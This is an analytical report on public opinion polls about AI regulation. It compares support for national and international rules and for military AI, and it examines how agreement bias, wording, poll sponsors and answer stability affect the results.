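People with more confidence in international rules and institutions tended to support military AI slightly more, by 0.10 per point, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. People who perceived greater risks from AI also tended to support it more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who see AI as dangerous want their own military to have it because they expect other countries to build it. Some respondents may also choose high numbers on every scale, which would make all of these relationships look more positive than they are.

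Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a group. But it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous defence system, the least popular use in every country. In the United Kingdom, support for that system averaged 3.89, just below the middle of the scale.

None of the questions were about rules. A person may approve of an army using AI to choose targets and still want a treaty that requires a human to approve each strike. Someone else may dislike military AI but oppose a treaty because they expect enemies to break it. The study therefore shows that hawkishness is modestly associated with accepting military AI, but not whether hawks prefer national rules.

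### Does trust predict the choice between national and international rules?

Comparing two surveys from 2025 gives a rough answer. Six countries were in both Pew's survey and the seven-country experiment.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | Chose international rules over national ones |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 54.7% |
| Germany | 70% | 53.6% |
| South Africa | 64% | 56.1% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 52.9% |
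| United States | 44% | 50.3% |
| Brazil | 36% | 54.0% |

If compensation explains people's preferences, the countries with the least trust in their own government should lean most towards international rules. Brazil leans that way, but the United States is the only one of the six countries with no clear preference, and Indians prefer international rules despite having the most trust in their own country. Six countries are too few to rule out a link, and a pattern across countries might not hold among the people within them.

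Congruence better explains how much people trust different regulators, especially within the EU. Compensation has some support as an explanation of which level people trust more in Greece, and weaker support in Italy and Spain. In these three countries, distrust of the national government would be most likely to make people prefer international rules, but the experiment included none of them. Its only EU country was Germany, where people trust the EU and their own government equally.

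## How firm are these opinions?

A majority supports government regulation of AI under most wordings of the question, but the gap of 3 or 4 points that surveys usually find between support for national and international rules may disappear when the wording changes. People tend to agree with proposals that sound reasonable, make up answers to questions they have never considered, and overlook costs that nobody mentions. Any of these habits can change a result by more than that gap.

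### Agreeing with whatever sounds reasonable

YouGov measured agreement bias, people's readiness to agree with a statement, by asking random groups of British adults about Ukraine in different ways. When people had to agree or disagree that their government was not doing enough to help, 24% agreed. When they could answer too little, too much or about right, 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the 7-point difference to agreement bias, but some of it may come from the added middle answer.

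Survey questions about AI often ask whether people agree with a statement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether they agreed that AI requires regulation, and average answers ranged from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China. Agreement bias probably raised these scores. But in a result from October 2022, cited in Dreksler and colleagues' review for the Brookings Institution, 71% of people across many countries *disagreed* that "AI regulation is not needed". Agreement bias cannot explain that figure, because it would have lowered it.

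The bias also can't create a gap between two kinds of regulation when pollsters ask about both in the same way, because people who agree with everything add equally to both figures. In the 2017 Morning Consult poll, 71% supported national regulation and 67% supported international regulation. If 20 of every 100 respondents agreed with everything, removing them would leave 51 of the other 80 in favour of national rules and 47 in favour of international ones, or 64% and 59%. The gap would grow from 4 points to 5.

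Polls can show a gap in support between national rules and a treaty because pollsters use different question formats. For example, one may ask people whether they agree with national rules, while another asks them to choose between a treaty and acting alone.

Surveys that present both sides before asking for an opinion reduce the problem, but some respondents agree with both. In a 2025 Program for Public Consultation survey, 81% found one argument for a treaty banning autonomous weapons convincing and 64% found one argument against it convincing, so at least 45% found both convincing. Many of them may have seen merit on each side, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result.

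### Answers made up on the spot

People seem surer that they want regulation than about who should provide it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that only 1% of US adults were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. When it asked whether the federal or state governments should take the lead, 33% were unsure. The contrast may be exaggerated if only the second question offered "not sure" as an answer. But RAND's respondents also chose "none of the above" more often than they chose any one overseer.

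Opinions about a treaty may rest on uncertain beliefs about other countries. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were equal and 33% were not sure. Seven months earlier, 48% of voters in a Morning Consult poll for TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, said the United States was leading. That poll did not offer a tie as an answer, and views may have changed between the polls, but a belief that varies this much is a weak basis for a firm view on signing an agreement with China.

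AI is also a low priority for most voters. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Many who call extinction likely may have formed that opinion only when asked, though people can hold firm opinions on things they rarely think about.

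The seven-country experiment, in which respondents compared three sets of proposals, provides more direct evidence that some preferences form during a survey. Respondents' preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly across the sets. Their preference for governments over technology firms was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since governments led by 2.9 points on average, their lead in the first set must have been about 0.6 points. The lead for international rules also grew. Respondents apparently already had a view on what AI rules should achieve, but decided who should make them during the survey.

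Another way to test how settled a view is is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on whether to build data centres in their area. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order both times. For AI's expected impact, the earlier answer accounts for about 41% of the variation in the later one (0.64 squared).

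These attitudes are far from random, but they are not fixed. Some of the change in answers was probably real, since opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Some was probably noise, because even people's reports of how often they used AI had a correlation of only 0.66 between surveys. The question of who should lead on regulation was asked only once, so nobody knows whether those answers would have been more or less stable.

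### Naming a danger but no cost

YouGov has also tested one-sided wording on a real treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. It randomly split a British sample into thirds and asked each group a different version of a question about whether the United Kingdom should leave. The first group was asked to agree or disagree that the country should leave to control who enters it. The second was asked to agree or disagree that it should stay so that everyone's rights have legal protection. The third got a neutral question.

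| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, to control who enters the country | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Stay, to protect human rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The lead for staying was 3 points with one slanted wording and 40 with the other. The wording mostly moved people who were undecided. Compared with the neutral question, the wording about rights added 13 points to "stay" without taking any from "leave". A treaty on AI is even less familiar to most people than this convention, which dates from 1950, so opinions about an AI treaty could be at least as easy to move.

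Wording made much less difference to support for a pause in AI development. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported the pause while 13% opposed it. Later that month, YouGov tested three versions of the question on separate groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the leaders' warning and 60% with the warning followed by a short statement of opposition. These results differed by at most 3 points, but all were at least 8 points below the original 69%.

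The warning may have had little effect because people already knew the case for caution. But briefly mentioning that some people disagree is different from naming a drawback. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67% support for a pause until stronger regulations are in place, but its question also named no drawback. When Fathom named a drawback of international coordination, the loss of some American control, support fell sharply.

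### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute, which presents its polls as a reason for lawmakers to act, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to find out whether support for rules depends on wording. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Five of the questions made people choose between two approaches, and three asked whether they supported a single proposal after reading what supporters and opponents say.

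The table summarises the wordings from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The last row is the survey's only question about international rules.

| Proposal | Alternative or objection | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures and security standards | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| More active government review of models before release | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
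| Formal review before release | Companies test their own models, and government acts after problems | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Safety standards led by government | Safety standards led by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
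| A formal review process, by executive order | Red tape, slower innovation and too much government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government tests for national-security risks | Too much government influence over companies, and slower development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence over US companies, and slower progress while China continues unrestricted | 55% | 26% | 19% |

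Oversight won on all eight questions, but the questions differed in policy as well as wording, so some of the 19-point range reflects what people thought of each policy. The institute says it used split samples for some topics, but the toplines list no separate sample sizes for these questions. If the same people answered all eight, some may have repeated their earlier choice to be consistent.

Support was higher for statements presented without drawbacks. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements that had no opposing argument, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support averaged 65% for the three federal proposals presented with an objection. Agreement bias, the omission of drawbacks and the appeal of an off switch could all have contributed to the difference.

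The alternative offered affected support even more than the wording did. The institute described the same temporary ban on more powerful AI in two questions, and 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. These answers fit a stable ranking, with safety standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Support for a policy can therefore differ widely between questions even when people's views are settled.

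International standards had the least support and the most opposition of the eight proposals presented with arguments for and against. The seven national proposals averaged 66% support, 11 points higher. The 16-point gap between international standards and the bill requiring safety tests is much too large to be due to chance. But respondents read a stronger argument against international standards than against the other proposals, because only that argument raised foreign influence and an unrestricted China. The question also described standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety" but didn't specify whether they would be binding.

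### The experiment nobody has run

No known survey on AI has randomly split its respondents between two versions of a proposal that differ only in whether the rules are called "national" or "international". None has done this with "binding" and "voluntary" either.

The seven-country experiment comes closest to testing the effect of "international". It varied the level of governance at random but showed people two proposals side by side. On legal force, Gallego and colleagues varied how international agreements would be enforced, not whether they would be binding. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between required and voluntary review under the same rule-maker, and they preferred required review by 65% to 22%. However, they saw both options at once, and both were national.

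An ordinary poll is too small for the missing experiment to work well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 71% and 67%, researchers would need about 2,100 people for each version, or 4,200 in total. Adding a version with rules from a scientific society would require another 2,100.

In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether wording affects support for managing AI in general. They asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management, using a different term for each random third of the sample. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that support does not depend much on what the technology is called, but the experiment did not test whether it depends on which rule-maker is named.

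### Who pays for the polls?

Many AI polls come from groups that want a particular result. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to test Democratic messages about AI. ITIF has views of its own and calls the poll's message "anti-technology, anti-business", but it accepts that the public's underlying worries are real.

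Polls for rival sponsors can look further apart than they are. TechNet reported that 71% of voters wanted a single national AI policy and 29% wanted 50 separate state policies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, but another 50% would let states act only until Congress passes a law. Together, 66% would accept federal rules replacing state ones, which is close to TechNet's 71%.

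The next table compares polls on similar subjects. The last column counts only people who took a side, because some pollsters offered "not sure" and others did not. The Fox News results come from Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

| Choice | Poll | Sponsor | Result | Share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal over state rules | TechNet | Industry | 71% to 29% | 71% |
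| | AI Policy Institute | Advocacy | 66% to 20% | 77% |
| | Annenberg | University | 52% to 15% | 78% |
| Safety or public protection over innovation | AI Policy Institute | Advocacy | 69% to 19% | 78% |
| | Fox News | News organisation | 80% to 19% | 81% |
| International coordination over acting alone, or opposing it | AI Policy Institute | Advocacy | 55% to 26% | 68% |
| | Fathom | Advocacy | 49% to 41% | 54% |
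| | Fox News | News organisation | 51% to 49% | 51% |

The sponsor made little difference on domestic questions, where the advocacy group's figures were no higher than those from the university and the news organisation. On international coordination, the AI Policy Institute's figure is clearly higher than those from Fathom and Fox News, but the institute asked people to support or oppose one proposal, while the other two asked them to choose between coordination and American independence. The form of the question seems to matter most among Republicans, who supported the institute's shared standards by 49% to 33%. In the Fox News poll less than a month earlier, 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently. Support was higher still for both treaties in the University of Maryland's 2024 survey.

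Two sponsors with similar aims can also get opposite results. The campaign group Demand Progress asked voters whether they trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, and 70% expressed distrust while only 12% expressed trust (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). A few months later Fathom, which also favours stronger oversight, found that 61% trusted technology companies, but it had asked about trust in general, which is easier to give than trust to put safety first.

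In TechNet's poll, support for a national policy rose only from 71% to 75% after a dozen questions that mostly favoured one. Sponsors probably have less influence over people's answers than over which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline.

How pollsters recruit people may be a greater worry. Pew Research Center warns that bad actors are using AI to fake answers at scale in opt-in surveys, which people can sign up for themselves. Pew selects its own panel at random, so the warning also favours its method, but it does apply to the AI Policy Institute's polling, which used opt-in panels.

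### Few questions repeat

Asking a question again in the same words is the simplest way to tell a lasting opinion from a passing one. Dreksler and colleagues drew on about 1,800 questions but found too few high-quality tracking surveys and too little use of tested measures. They did not count how many questions repeat. In their Brookings review, they add that the United States had no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI, and that the nearest equivalents were one in Germany and three in the United Kingdom.

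Unless polls repeat the same wording, it is hard to tell whether people have changed their minds or are answering a different question. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by secondraven, cites two American polls from 2025. Ipsos found that 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% thought the reverse. Pew found that 50% were concerned and 10% were excited.

The few questions that do repeat are mostly about regulation in general, and they show steady or growing support:

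- The Centre for the Governance of AI found growing agreement between 2017 and 2023, in the United States and Europe, that AI needs careful management.
- Support for regulation rose from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022, according to the Brookings review.
- About 81% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), a set of January polls in competitive areas, compared with 78% nationally in June.

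Pollsters are known to have repeated only one treaty question, the Maryland one on autonomous weapons, and support fell. They are not known to have repeated any question about whether scientists should make the rules.

### Can many weak polls make a strong case?

A defender of these polls could reply that their faults differ. If an advocacy group, a university and a news organisation use different formats in different countries and still get the same answer, no single fault can explain it. This is right as long as the polls do not share a fault. Suppose each poll has its own error, typically of size *s*, and all of them share another error of size *c*. The typical error in the average of *k* polls is

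√(*c*² + *s*²/*k*)

If *s* is 10 points and *c* is 5, one poll is typically wrong by about 11 points and the average of 16 polls by about 5.6. Even averaging a thousand polls would not bring the typical error below 5 points, because averaging does not reduce an error they all share.

The evidence that these opinions are firm is strongest for national policy. Majorities favour government rules whether polls ask them to agree or disagree, choose between options, or read objections first. This holds in polls for universities, news organisations and campaigners. These formats have no obvious bias in common. Swartz also reports that voters support AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. Most respondents agree that there should be rules with some legal force, but not on which public body should write them.

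Public support for an international AI treaty is only partly firm. Most people in several countries approve of an international agreement with a clear purpose, and in most of the countries where researchers have compared international with national rules, people slightly prefer international ones. But support among Americans ranges from 34% to 81% depending on the terms, and poll results conflict on whether international rules are more popular than national ones. Many people also doubt that an agreement would work. In a survey cited in the Brookings review, 58% of UK adults were sceptical that countries could cooperate effectively on AI safety.

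On scientific self-regulation, the main finding the polls share is that Americans trust scientists or independent experts more than the federal government on AI. Repeating that result in more surveys would not show that people want scientists to write the rules.
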